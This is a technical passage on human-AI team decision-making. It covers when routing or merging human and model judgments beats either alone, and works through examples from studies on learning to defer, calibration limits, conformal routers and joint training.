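A team can do well even when the person and the model are weak in the same region. In an example from Donahue and colleagues, the person's losses are 1.48 in region 1 and 0.02 in region 2, and the model's are 0.53 and 0.47, so both do worse in region 1. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the team's loss is 0.45, the same as in scenario 3.

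The two cases give the same result because, once the model's average loss is fixed, only the difference aᵢ − hᵢ in each region affects the team's loss. That difference is −0.95 in region 1 and 0.45 in region 2 in both cases. Anything that makes a region equally harder for the person and the model cancels out. For example, the doctor and the program both did worse on blurred photographs, and dividing the work still helped. If the model does badly in a region but the person does even worse, giving that region to the person increases the team's loss.

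When both parties struggle in the same regions, however, their losses must vary more to leave the same difference between them. In the counterexample, the person's loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly one and a half grades. Donahue and colleagues point out that such variation may be hard to arrange. Changing where a model does well may require retraining, which does not always work. An organisation has more control over human performance because it can assign several people to a region to reduce the loss there.

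### Counting disagreements

Checking these conditions requires the losses for each region. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives a condition that requires only a count of right and wrong answers. Suppose each case has a yes-or-no answer, and the team keeps every answer on which the person and the model agree. The team's answers then differ from the model's only where the team sided with the person against the model. The team is more accurate than the model if it was right in most of those cases, and more accurate than the person if it was right in most of the cases where it sided with the model against the person. It is more accurate than both exactly when both conditions hold.

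When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, and over many cases the party with the higher overall accuracy is right more often. Siding with the weaker party at random therefore lowers accuracy, so a team needs a way to tell which disagreements the weaker party is right about.

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians gave an answer, saw a model's suggestion (simulated in five of the sets) and then gave a final answer. In three sets, the final answers were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the model's. In the other four, the model was more accurate than the clinicians, and when clinicians kept an answer the model disagreed with, they were wrong more often than right. For instance, radiologists reading knee scans kept their answer 440 times when the model disagreed, and were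 right 202 of those times. Their final answers were 77% accurate, compared with 76% for their first answers and 80% for the model's.

Endoscopists examining growths in the bowel reached 80% accuracy with a model's help, compared with 77% unaided and 73% for the model alone. When they disagreed with the model, they kept their own answer 1,205 times and were right 954 times, and they switched to the model's answer 1,367 times and were right 827 times.

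In practice, clinicians sometimes also abandon an answer that they and the model share, so Campagner and colleagues extend the condition to cover this. In each direction, right decisions must outnumber wrong ones by more than the number of shared right answers the team spoils minus the number of shared wrong answers it corrects. In a study of spinal fractures, orthopaedists spoiled 16 and corrected 10, so each margin had to exceed 6. The margins were 36 and 33, and the orthopaedists' accuracy rose from 79% to 88%.

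### Why confidence is not enough

When a person and a model disagree, following whoever is more confident is not a safe rule, even if both give calibrated probabilities. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, and showed that the same holds for any other fixed rule of this kind.

Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no questions on which two or more parties each state a calibrated probability that the answer is yes. A rule uses only those probabilities to choose a final answer. They call a rule *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the weakest party in every setting. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same party, except when another party is certain, meaning that it gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (When the chosen party's probability is exactly 0.5, the rule must also always answer the same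 way.) Any rule that switches between parties without such certainty will do worse than all of them in some settings.

A small example with 64 cases, built using the method in their proof, shows how this happens. In each case, the rule follows the person or the model, whichever is more confident.

| Number of cases | Correct answer | Person's probability of yes | Model's probability of yes | Rule's answer |
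|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0.9 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 27 | Yes | 0.9 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 3 | No | 0.4 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 27 | Yes | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 1 | Yes |

The person is perfectly calibrated. Of the 30 cases to which the person gives a probability of 0.9, 27 are yes. Of the 5 at 0.4, 2 are yes, and all the cases at 1 are yes. The same is true of the model. Alone, each makes 5 mistakes (92.2% accuracy). The rule makes 6 (90.6%). Averaging the two probabilities and rounding gives the same 6 mistakes.

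The rule goes wrong because calibration describes an average over all the cases a party gives the same probability. The person's 0.9 is correct on average over the 30 cases, of which 27 are yes and three are no. But the model gives the 27 yes cases a probability of 1 and the three no cases a probability of 0.4. So when the person gives 0.9 and the model gives 0.4, the true probability of yes is zero.

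A rule that always answers no when the person gives 0.9 and the model gives 0.4 can be wrong elsewhere, because the same pair can also mean yes. Suppose 18 yes cases get this pair. The person also gives 0.9 to 2 no cases, which the model puts at 0, and the model also gives 0.4 to 27 no cases, which the person puts at 0. Both are again perfectly calibrated (18 out of 20 and 18 out of 45), but now every case with this pair is a yes. The team can't tell from the two probabilities alone which situation it is in.

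The general proof extends this construction. If a rule does not always follow a given party, it must contradict that party for some combination of probabilities. For each party, Peng and colleagues build a setting around such a combination in which the rule does worse than that party and no better than the others. In an equal mix of these settings, the rule does worse than every party.

Certainty is an exception because no further information can change it. If a calibrated party gives a probability of 1, the answer is yes in every such case, whatever anyone else thinks. One party can therefore make the decisions by default, while the other overrules only the mistakes it is certain about. This guarantee does not hold at a probability of 0.95.

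The rule lacks data on how the two parties behave together, which would come from past cases that record the person's output, the model's output and the correct answer. In the 64-case example, such records would show that the correct answer was no in every case with the pair 0.9 and 0.4, and a rule fitted to them would make no mistakes. Learning to defer relies on such data. Independent errors would be another solution. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror if jurors are each right more than half the time and err independently. But nobody can guarantee that a person and a model err independently.

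The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not show how often a rule based on confidence fails in practice. Such a rule can work well on a particular task, as it did in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, but only data from that task can show whether it does. The result also covers only accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If the loss is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the weaker party.

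### What choosing leaves out

Even with plenty of joint data, a router can use only what it can observe. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a router reaches the lowest possible loss only if it can identify exactly the cases on which the person is more likely to be right. The more finely the person's skill varies from case to case, the more information the router needs about it, and in the extreme that information would be enough to make the person unnecessary.

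When a person has side information that the router lacks, it can limit the router's accuracy in a way that more data cannot fix. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the cases in some region. A doctor who can examine the patient is right on 95% of them when the examination is informative and 55% when it is not, and half of the examinations are informative. The doctor averages 75%, so a router with no information about the examination leaves every case to the model and gets 80%. If it received data on which examinations were informative, it could send those cases to the doctor and reach 87.5%. The gap closes only if the router receives that information, or if the side information never changes whether the doctor or the model is more accurate.

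Choosing between the person's answer and the model's can also waste evidence when neither has enough to decide alone. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025), two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four labels is correct. Suppose the labels are equally common diagnoses, and the model gets one fact from the patient's vital signs while the doctor learns the other from the patient's history. Each can rule out two diagnoses but must guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. A team that chooses between them is also right half the time, whichever it picks, while a system that receives both facts is always right.

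The limit of one half depends on the guesses being random. If the doctor always assumed that the model's fact was a no, the doctor would be right whenever it was a no. A router that saw this fact could send exactly those cases to the doctor and reach 75%, which is still less than merging achieves. Merging does better because it keeps the doctor's fact, which a router discards when it chooses the model's answer. Even when the doctor guesses wrong, both diagnoses that the doctor has not ruled out contain that fact.

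A simple way to merge a person's answer with a model's probabilities is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the model's probability for each possible answer by how often the person gives their current response when that answer is correct, then scales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model looks at a blurred picture and gives 45% to cat, 40% to dog and 15% to fox, and the person says "fox". In past data, this person said "fox" for 50% of foxes, 40% of dogs and 5% of cats. The products are 0.0225 for cat, 0.16 for dog and 0.075 for fox, so the merged probability of dog is about 62%. The model's top answer was cat and the person's was fox, so a team that had to pick one of those answers could not have chosen dog. Merging can therefore do better than both parties within a single region, a possibility that the second assumption of Donahue and colleagues excludes.

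In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested a more elaborate version on 4,800 distorted photographs of objects in 16 categories. Their method also used the person's stated confidence (low, medium or high) and estimated the correlation between the two parties' scores. On the most distorted images, combining only the labels gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding both parties' confidence and a correction for the categories each tended to confuse raised this to 74.8%. The networks' confidence contributed the most, probably in part because it covered all 16 categories, while each person rated only the answer they chose.

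The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, against about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. The lower correlation let a mixed pair beat both two people and two networks, even when one member was weaker than the other. The mixed pair had this advantage only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences, and the theory predicts some limit even at zero correlation. AlexNet, for example, was so weak that pairing it with a person did not always beat pairing two people. Steyvers and colleagues compared mixed pairs with other pairs rather than with each party alone. Two people were harder to beat than one, since merging their decisions in this way improved on one person's.

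Merging works less well when both parties use the same evidence. The simple Bayesian method assumes that the person's response and the model's output are independent given the correct answer. If both looked at the same picture, the method counts some of the evidence twice and its predictions are overconfident. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the best-calibrated version of a network never produced the best merged predictions on the photographs Steyvers and colleagues used. It did on skin images, when the network used only the image and a simulated person used only the patient's age, sex and lesion location.

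*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about people who use AI advice imperfectly. As the information held by the person and the AI overlaps more, the AI has to be more capable before its advice helps. Bypassing the person also becomes better at a lower level of AI capability, so the team beats both the person and the AI over a narrower range of capability. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how human and model errors must be correlated to guarantee a gain, and finds that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on a range of real forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make the models' errors run opposite to people's had little effect.

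The gain also depends on what information the person provides. Pugnana and colleagues compared merging with deferral on about 4,400 chest X-rays. When the simulated expert gave only a verdict of healthy or unhealthy, merging did no better than deferral. When the expert gave a probability for each of four conditions, merging was up to about 5 percentage points more accurate than deferral. Some of that improvement may come from consulting more doctors, because each probability was the share of a group of at least three doctors who had reported that condition, while the verdict imitated a single opinion.

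Both methods leave out conversation, in which a person and a model may reach an answer that neither gave at first. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) therefore excludes such exchanges from its limits on team accuracy.

Merging takes the person's time on every case where it is used, so the work still has to be divided. Pugnana and colleagues combine merging with division. Their system predicts how much the person's input would lower the expected loss on each case and requests it only when the reduction exceeds a threshold, set to keep requests within a budget. The model decides the remaining cases alone.

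## Choosing who decides each case

Suppose a model is already trained and won't be retrained for the cases it is assigned. For each new case, the router needs to know the expected loss if the model decides and the expected loss if the person does. In the photograph example, both came from known error rates. With real cases, the router has to estimate them from the description of the case, and these estimates are harder to get right than the rule that uses them.

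### The rule for a single case

Let a(x) be the model's expected loss on cases with description x, h(x) the person's expected loss on them, and c the cost of asking the person. The router sends the case to the person when

h(x) + c < a(x)

and leaves it with the model otherwise. With several experts, it adds each expert's fee to that expert's expected loss and picks the lowest total, or the model if no expert beats it.

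Suppose a clinic screens for a disease. A missed case counts as a loss of 10, a false alarm as 1 and a doctor's reading as 0.2. The doctor is wrong about 5% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. If the model's calibrated probability of disease is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for referring the patient and 10p for not referring, so the model should refer when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The doctor's expected loss, including the reading, is 0.2 + 0.05 × (10p + 1 − p).

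| Probability of disease | Model's better action | Model's expected loss | Doctor's expected loss plus cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Don't refer | 0.10 | 0.25 | Model |
| 9% | Don't refer | 0.90 | 0.29 | Doctor |
| 50% | Refer | 0.50 | 0.48 | Doctor |
| 70% | Refer | 0.30 | 0.57 | Model |

The router sends patients to the doctor when the probability is between about 2.6% and 52%. The doctor's review helps most near 9%, where the model's two actions are almost equally bad. A router that picked the patients closest to 50% would gain almost nothing from the doctor's time.

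### What an answer is worth before anyone gives it

The rule above assumes that the system adopts whatever the person answers. It could instead treat the answer as evidence and then choose the best decision, as in the merging methods described earlier. It has to decide whether to ask before it knows the answer, so it averages over the answers the person might give:

value of asking = lowest expected loss without the answer − average of the lowest expected loss with each possible answer

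The system asks when this value exceeds c. The value is never negative, because the system can always ignore the answer.

For example, suppose a model puts 60% on mild disease and 40% on moderate disease. A doctor grades one step too high 80% of the time and correctly the rest of the time. Asking costs 0.1. Without the doctor, the best decision is "mild", with an expected loss of 0.4. Adopting the doctor's grade would give a loss of 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the first rule leaves the case with the model. But the doctor's possible answers are informative:

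- "Mild" has a probability of 12%, and the disease is then certainly mild.
- "Severe" has a probability of 32%, and the disease is then certainly moderate.
- "Moderate" has a probability of 56%, made up of 48% mild and 8% moderate. The best decision is "mild", which is wrong in the 8%.

Asking lowers the expected loss by 0.32, to 0.08, so the system should ask. The two rules differ much less on yes-or-no questions that get a yes-or-no answer. Such an answer is useful only if it changes the decision, so the system either follows it or does the opposite.

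The calculation requires knowing how the person errs, and a new system doesn't know that yet. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) study a system that learns to correct experts' answers while it decides whom to ask. Their example is a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. While the correction is still poor, such an expert looks like a poor choice. If the system stops asking it, the system gets no more data to improve the correction. Their algorithm therefore allows for the loss from unfinished learning and favours experts whose corrected loss could still turn out low. On four streams of test data, it had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

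### A limited supply of human effort

If people can take only a fixed number of cases, the router ranks the cases by a(x) − h(x) and sends people the highest-ranked ones, as long as the difference is positive. This has the same effect as raising c until the number of cases fits. If some cases take longer than others, ranking by gain per minute works well when each case takes only a small part of the available time.

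Raghu and colleagues also let the effort vary from case to case. Write h(x, k) for the human loss when case x gets k units of effort, such as k doctors' opinions. The problem is to split the cases into a set S for the model and a set T for people, and to choose the effort kₓ for each case in T, so as to minimise

Σ a(x) over S + Σ h(x, kₓ) over T

with total effort no greater than a budget B. Giving everything to the model and giving everything to people are both special cases.

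To simplify the problem, they fix the share α of cases that the model will take and spread the effort evenly over the rest. With a budget of one opinion per case, automating half the cases leaves two opinions for each remaining case, and in general k = 1/(1 − α). Each case then gets a *triage score*, the human loss minus the model loss:

τ(x) = h(x, k) − a(x)

The model takes the cases with the highest scores. For a given α, this minimizes the total loss, which equals the loss if people decided every case at that level of effort, minus the sum of the scores of the cases the model takes. Repeating the calculation for different values of α shows how much to automate.

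An organisation may also consider a model's mistake worse than a person's. Raghu and colleagues account for this by multiplying a(x) by a factor λ. A high λ favours giving cases to people, but cases on which the model makes no mistakes stay with the model however large λ is.

### The retinopathy study

In 2019 Raghu and colleagues tried this on the retinal photographs described earlier. Their best division had an error rate of about 3.5%, compared with about 5.5% for doctors alone and 4% for the network alone. The same pattern held when the budget allowed two or three opinions per photograph instead of one. The network is old, but the study still clearly shows how the gain arises.

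Part of the gain comes from matching photographs to whoever grades them better. The rest comes from the time the network frees, which lets several doctors grade each remaining photograph and settle it by majority vote. Compared with full automation, the reduction in loss is

Σ [a(x) − h(x, 1)] + Σ [h(x, 1) − h(x, k)]

with both sums over the cases that people keep. The first sum is the gain from matching with one doctor per photograph, and the second is the gain from further opinions. The 3.5% figure combines them.

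The hypothetical clinic with 1,000 photographs shows how much the second part can matter. The program alone makes 48 mistakes, and giving each of the 200 blurred photographs to one doctor cuts this to 28. If the clinic can afford 1,000 readings, five doctors can read each blurred photograph. If the doctors err independently, their majority answer is wrong on about 0.9% of these photographs instead of 10%, and the total falls to about 10 mistakes. If the same photographs fool every doctor, the total stays at 28.

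The time a model frees for doctors can justify dividing the cases even where matching each case to the better decider would not. A doctor who errs on 10% of the cases in a region does worse than a model that errs on 8%, but a majority vote of three such doctors, erring independently, is wrong on only 2.8%. However, hospitals without a model could also move readings from easy photographs to hard ones. Raghu and colleagues' all-human baseline gave every photograph the same number of readings, so hospitals might get some of the improvement over doctors without a network.

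When the researchers ranked the photographs by the network's uncertainty, they could separate out 35% of the set on which the network made no errors. Using separately trained error predictors raised that share to 44%. A network that makes no mistakes on 1,000 photographs could still have a true error rate of around 0.3%. A few errors can also greatly reduce the error-free share. On a second collection with noisier labels, two misjudged photographs in one of three training runs cut it from 24% to 10%.

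### Estimating the two error rates

The simplest estimate of a model's error is its own uncertainty. Raghu and colleagues measure uncertainty as m(1 − m), where m is the network's output for "refer", between 0 and 1. Uncertainty is highest when m is 0.5. Using this measure alone to divide the photographs between the doctors and the network gave better results than either the doctors or the network alone.

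The researchers got better results by adding two small networks. One learned to predict whether the main network's verdict would match the doctors'. To train the other, they split each photograph's grades into two groups and recorded whether the groups reached different verdicts. This network learned to predict such disagreement, which the researchers used as an estimate of human error. The triage score was the difference between the two predictions. Results were much better again when the researchers ranked photographs by the errors that doctors and the main network had actually made, but a router in use would not have this information. The researchers suggest that improving the error estimates might help more than small improvements in the diagnoses.

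A model's confidence is a weak stand-in for its error because networks are often confident and wrong. Even calibrated confidence gives no information about how well the person would do on the case. Disagreement between doctors is also a weak stand-in for human error, because when they all make the same mistake on a photograph, their agreement makes it look easy.

Records of human decisions are also often sparse. Once a router is running, people mostly see the cases it sends them, so the organisation gradually stops learning how well they would handle the rest. It may also stop learning about the model if only an expert can tell whether the model was right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting of this kind. It proves that a learning method that is efficient in every situation must keep collecting expert labels, even at confidence levels where the model should decide alone.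 Without those labels, the method can't rule out that the model is slightly worse than it seems and that asking an expert would be better. The number of labels needed at each level grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, so the checks continue indefinitely but become less frequent.

Sometimes the decision itself determines whether anyone sees the outcome, which researchers call the *selective labels problem*. Suppose a loan officer approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 70 of those approved default. The officer refuses the other 300, of whom 150 would have repaid. The bank's records show an error rate of 10% (70 of 700), but the real rate is 22% (220 of 1,000), because nobody observes the wrong refusals. A router trained on these records will overestimate the officer's accuracy. It also has no outcomes for checking the model on the kinds of applicant the officer usually refuses.

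In medicine, the "correct" answer is often a panel's consensus, as it was in the retinopathy study. Suppose such a panel is wrong on 2% of cases, individual doctors make the same mistakes, and the model gets those cases right. The doctors' measured error is then 2 points too low and the model's is 2 points too high. That shifts the comparison by 4 points, more than the 1.5-point gap between the doctors and the network in the study.

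### Cases that look alike to the model

A different approach is to look for places where the model has run out of useful distinctions and test whether people can still make some. If two patients have identical X-rays and a doctor can tell better than chance which of them is ill, the doctor has information that the X-ray lacks. Identical X-rays almost never occur, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, relax the idea. They start with a class of models F, such as all small decision trees or a list of available products. A group of cases is *indistinguishable* to F if, within the group, no model's output f(X) has more than a slight relationship with the true outcome Y:

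|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ ε for every f in F

Their method divides all cases into such groups. Within each group it fits a simple regression that predicts the outcome from the person's answer alone. They prove that, in every group,

squared error of the regression + 4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ squared error of any model in F + 2ε

where Ŷ is the person's answer. If the person's answers are unrelated to the outcome in some group, the regression ignores them there. The method therefore uses people only where they add something, and the covariance gives a minimum for how much.

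For example, suppose half the patients in a group are ill and, with ε = 0, no model in F can distinguish them from the healthy ones. The models' best prediction is a 50% probability of illness for everyone, which has a squared error of 0.25. A doctor answers "ill" for 80% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones. The covariance between the doctor's answer and illness is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.125, so using the doctor's answers lowers the squared error by at least 4 × 0.125² = 0.0625. The predicted probability becomes 73% after "ill" and 22% after "healthy".

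What such a result means depends on F. If F contains only simple models, the doctor may just be using a more complex rule on the same image, and a bigger model could learn it. If F contains every rule that anyone could feasibly compute, the doctor must have side information.

Alur and colleagues tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models from a public competition to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority verdict of five radiologists served as the truth, and three other radiologists stood for the human decision-makers. Overall, the radiologists and the models did about equally well. But the method picked out 148 patients, 29.6% of the total, for whom all eight models gave the same answer, "atelectasis". The published rates imply these counts:

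| | Found, of 106 with atelectasis | Cleared, of 42 without | Correct, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperform the models on these patients. They use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same answer. With plain right-or-wrong scoring, two radiologists beat the models by one patient and the third does clearly worse.

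The radiologists' answers contain information, but its value depends on the loss. Of these patients, 72% had atelectasis, compared with 79% of those for whom radiologist 1 said "yes" and 49% of those for whom radiologist 1 said "no". Asking this radiologist therefore changes the best decision only if the clinic's threshold for acting lies between 49% and 79%. If missing atelectasis is clearly worse than a false alarm, the threshold is below 49% and the clinic should act on all 148 patients without asking. The radiologists in this experiment saw only the X-ray, and a doctor who can examine the patient might do better.

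A second test used photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle. The task was to predict whether each group had escaped. A predictor built so that no small decision tree could improve on it was 72.2% accurate, while the best set of human judges was 67.3% accurate. But among photographs that the predictor scored similarly, the human judgments were still related to the outcome. The trees used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, and the judges apparently noticed something else.

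Dividing cases into such groups is hard when the class of models is rich. The method also assumes that new cases resemble old ones and that predictions do not affect outcomes, so it doesn't solve the selective labels problem.

### Several experts and few labelled decisions

With several experts, the router needs an error estimate for each. Many methods get these estimates by having every expert label every training case, which few organisations can afford. These methods also require retraining when an expert joins or leaves. Recent work tries to use far fewer labels, from about 1,500 per expert down to under a hundred.

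One approach uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's single answer into a set of plausible answers. The builder takes some cases with known answers and scores each by one minus the model's probability for the correct answer. For 90% coverage, the builder sets the cut-off so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it. If the cut-off is 0.7, the set for a new case contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. For example, if the model gives a photograph 55% for cat, 35% for dog and 10% for fox, the set is {cat, dog}. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, at least 90% of the sets will contain the correct answer on average.

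Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, let the model decide when the set has one answer. When it has several, they send the case to the expert who has been most accurate at telling those answers apart. The photograph above would go to an expert who is mediocre overall but reliable at telling cats from dogs. The method needs only a short record of each expert's past answers and no training beyond the original model. The builder tunes the coverage level on held-out human decisions.

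They tested it on two image datasets. CIFAR-10H contains small photographs in ten categories, with labels from 2,571 people. HAM10000 contains images of skin lesions in seven categories, and for these they simulated nine experts. The table gives results for one of three networks, with the most accurate of four trained routers for comparison.

| | CIFAR-10H accuracy | Sent to people | Labels per expert | HAM10000 accuracy | Sent to people | Labels per expert |
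|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91.7% | 0% | – | 81.2% | 0% | – |
| Best expert alone | 99.0% | 100% | – | 80.6% | 100% | – |
| Trained router | 99.6% | 100% | 50,000 | 89.2% | 15% | 8,000 |
| Conformal router | 99.2% | 49% | 1,500 | 89.6% | 39% | 840 |

Which router is better depends on how much weight human effort is given. On CIFAR-10H, the trained router gains 0.4 points of accuracy by sending twice as many photographs to people, so the conformal router has the lower team loss when each human answer counts for more than about 0.8% of a mistake. On HAM10000, the trained router has the lower team loss when an answer counts for more than about 1.8% of a mistake, partly because its training also improved the underlying model. Bary and colleagues estimate that a trained router needs between 11,000 and 26,000 labels per expert to outperform theirs reliably on CIFAR-10H. Their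 method assumes that an expert is equally good on all cases within a category, so it would not detect that a doctor struggles only with blurred images.

The coverage guarantee is an average over all cases, so coverage can be very low for rare ones. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, note that a system can reach 90% overall by covering 96% of common cases and under 1% of rare ones. A fraudulent payment may then get the set {not fraud}, and the model decides it without human review. Setting a separate cut-off for each class fixes this. Across 15 datasets, including credit, fraud and medical data, it raised coverage of the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

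Singh and colleagues also calculate the break-even cost of a human review, assuming reviewers make no mistakes. It equals the reduction in the cost of automated errors per case, divided by the share of cases reviewed. If review cuts that error cost from 0.05 to 0.02 per case and a fifth of cases are reviewed, the break-even cost is 0.03 ÷ 0.2 = 0.15 per review. Mistakes by reviewers lower it.

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses conformal prediction sets to choose a group of experts rather than one. In simulations based on the CIFAR-10H labels, selecting from five experts gave 98.5% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for the model and about 95.2% for a single expert. But all five experts have to give a first answer before the system selects among them, so the method improves accuracy without saving effort.

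Another approach is to train a model on what experts have in common, so that it needs only a few decisions from a new expert to predict how that expert will perform. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) train a network to predict from a handful of an expert's past decisions whether that expert will be right on a new image. They use these predictions to fill in missing labels, then train a router on the completed data. With 100 labels from each simulated expert on CIFAR-10, the combined system of model and experts reached about 89% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a deliberately weak model. On traffic signs, 86 labels per expert raised accuracy from 74.8% to 92.9%. Half of the experts in these tests were new to the system, which received 50 decisions from each expert before routing cases. The method needs clean examples, because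 inconsistent errors in an expert's first few decisions lead to wrong predictions about that expert.

*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) sorts people into a few error profiles and matches each newcomer to one of them. The system then corrects the person's answers instead of routing cases. For 80 people who had labeled images in one dataset, correction raised accuracy from 83.6% to 98.9%, with test answers simulated from their measured error rates. On CIFAR-10H, using a single profile for everyone lowered average accuracy from 94.0% to 91.1%, while using two profiles raised it to 99.3%.

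The available experts may also change from one case to the next. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses this with a router that learns during use. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the router chose considerably more accurate experts than a rule that picked one at random whenever the model's confidence was below 50%.

### What a misdirected case costs

Sending a case to the wrong decision-maker increases the expected loss by |h(x) + c − a(x)|, the difference between the two expected losses. An estimation error has no effect if it doesn't change which loss is lower, and a wrong choice adds little when the two losses are nearly equal. The router's estimates therefore matter most where the losses for the person and the model differ greatly.

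In the photograph example, with no charge for readings, sending a sharp photograph to the doctor adds 0.04 expected mistakes, and leaving a blurred one with the program adds 0.10. If the router misdirects a share r of each kind, the team makes 28 + 52r mistakes, which is fewer than the program's 48 as long as r is below about 38%. Misdirection adds more mistakes when the doctor's time is limited. If the doctor has time for only 200 photographs, each sharp one sent to the doctor pushes a blurred one back to the program, and the two errors together add 0.14 expected mistakes. With 80 such swaps, the team makes about 39 mistakes instead of 28. When cases queue for the doctor, an unnecessary referral can also delay other cases.

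Ramgolam and colleagues measured how weak experts affect a team's accuracy. Each simulated expert was always right on some of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and always wrong on the rest. The table shows how far the team's accuracy was above or below the model's own 76.3%.

| Categories each expert knows | Two routers that adapt to each expert | Router fine-tuned on each expert | One router for all experts |
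|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | +12.7 and +12.9 | +9.4 | +9.3 |
| 5 of 10 | +4.9 and +4.4 | −4.1 | −3.8 |
| 2 of 10 | −3.6 and −0.9 | −12.3 | −11.8 |

A router that never sent an image to an expert would have scored zero in every row. With the weakest experts, all four routers scored below zero because they kept sending images to people who were bound to get them wrong. An organisation can guard against this by comparing the router with the model alone on cases it did not use for training, and by repeating the comparison whenever the experts change.

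## Training a model for the cases it will keep

A router can only use the strengths a model already has. If a builder knows before training that a person will take some cases, the builder can train the model to use its limited capacity on the rest. In *staged training*, the builder trains the model for standalone accuracy first and then fits a router around it. In *joint training*, the builder trains the model and the router together to lower team loss. In the three-region example, staged training picks rule A, and the best router then brings the team's error to 7.5%. Joint training could pick rule B and bring the error to 2%.

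Wilder and colleagues developed two methods of joint training and tested them on galaxy images and on the lymph-node slides described earlier. Their training data are logged cases, each with a description x, a correct answer y and an answer h that a person gave.

### The team objective

Let q(x) be 1 if the router asks the person about case x and 0 if it does not. Let m(x) be the model's own answer, m(x, h) the system's answer once it has seen h, and c the cost of asking. The goal is the lowest average of

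q(x) · [loss(y, m(x, h)) + c] + (1 − q(x)) · loss(y, m(x))

Standalone training minimises only the last loss, over all cases, as if q were always 0.

Gradient-based training cannot use a router that outputs only 0 or 1, because a tiny change in the parameters usually flips no decision and so gives no slope to follow. During training, q therefore takes any value between 0 and 1. The simplest smooth objective is the formula above with fractional q, but it often made training unstable. Wilder and colleagues instead blend the two answers first and then measure the loss of the blend:

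ℓ(y, q · h + (1 − q) · m(x)) + c · q

Here ℓ is any standard training loss, m(x) is the model's list of probabilities, and h puts probability 1 on the person's answer. The formula uses that answer whenever the system consults the person. A separate network that combined h with the case description did slightly worse and added parameters.

Once training ends, the system has to turn the fractional q into a decision. It asks the person when

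(1 − q) · (the model's highest probability) < q

If q is 0.4, the system asks whenever the model's top answer has a probability below two-thirds. If q is above 0.5, it always asks.

### How a case stops shaping the model

The simplest objective weights the model's own loss on a case by 1 − q. The gradient shrinks by the same factor, so a case with q = 0.9 moves the model's parameters a tenth as much as it would in standalone training. The router therefore reweights regions as a builder could by hand. In the three-region example, the left region holds 40% of the cases. If q is 0.9 there and 0 elsewhere, the left region's weight falls to 0.04, and rule B, which errs only on the left, has the lowest weighted error. The best rule changes from A to B once q on the left passes 0.375.

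The human answer matters more in the blended loss. With log loss, for example, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The last column shows how steeply the loss falls as the model raises that probability from 0.2, which is how strongly the case influences the model.

| Router | Person's answer | Blended probability of the correct answer | Pull on the model |
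|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | Not used | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| q = 0.9 | Right | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| q = 0.9 | Wrong | 0.02 | 5.0 |

With log loss, a case that the person got right almost stops affecting the model, while a case that the person got wrong keeps its full effect, however high q is, and also pushes q down. The model therefore learns less from regions where the person does well. The average effect of a case is about 7% of its standalone value where the person is right 95% of the time, and about 41% where the person is right only 60% of the time.

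Training without those cases helps the model only if fitting them made it worse on the cases it keeps. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove when this happens. At the end of standalone training, the gradient from the cases that the best router would send to the person cancels the gradient from the cases that the model would keep. Unless both gradients are zero, a small step can lower the loss on the kept cases, so the standalone model is not the best one for the team.

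For example, standalone training gives the earlier single-score model a compromise between the two regions. If a person decides the cases in one region, joint training can move the score to the correct value for the other, which eliminates the model's loss there. Joint training would gain nothing if the model had a separate score for each region.

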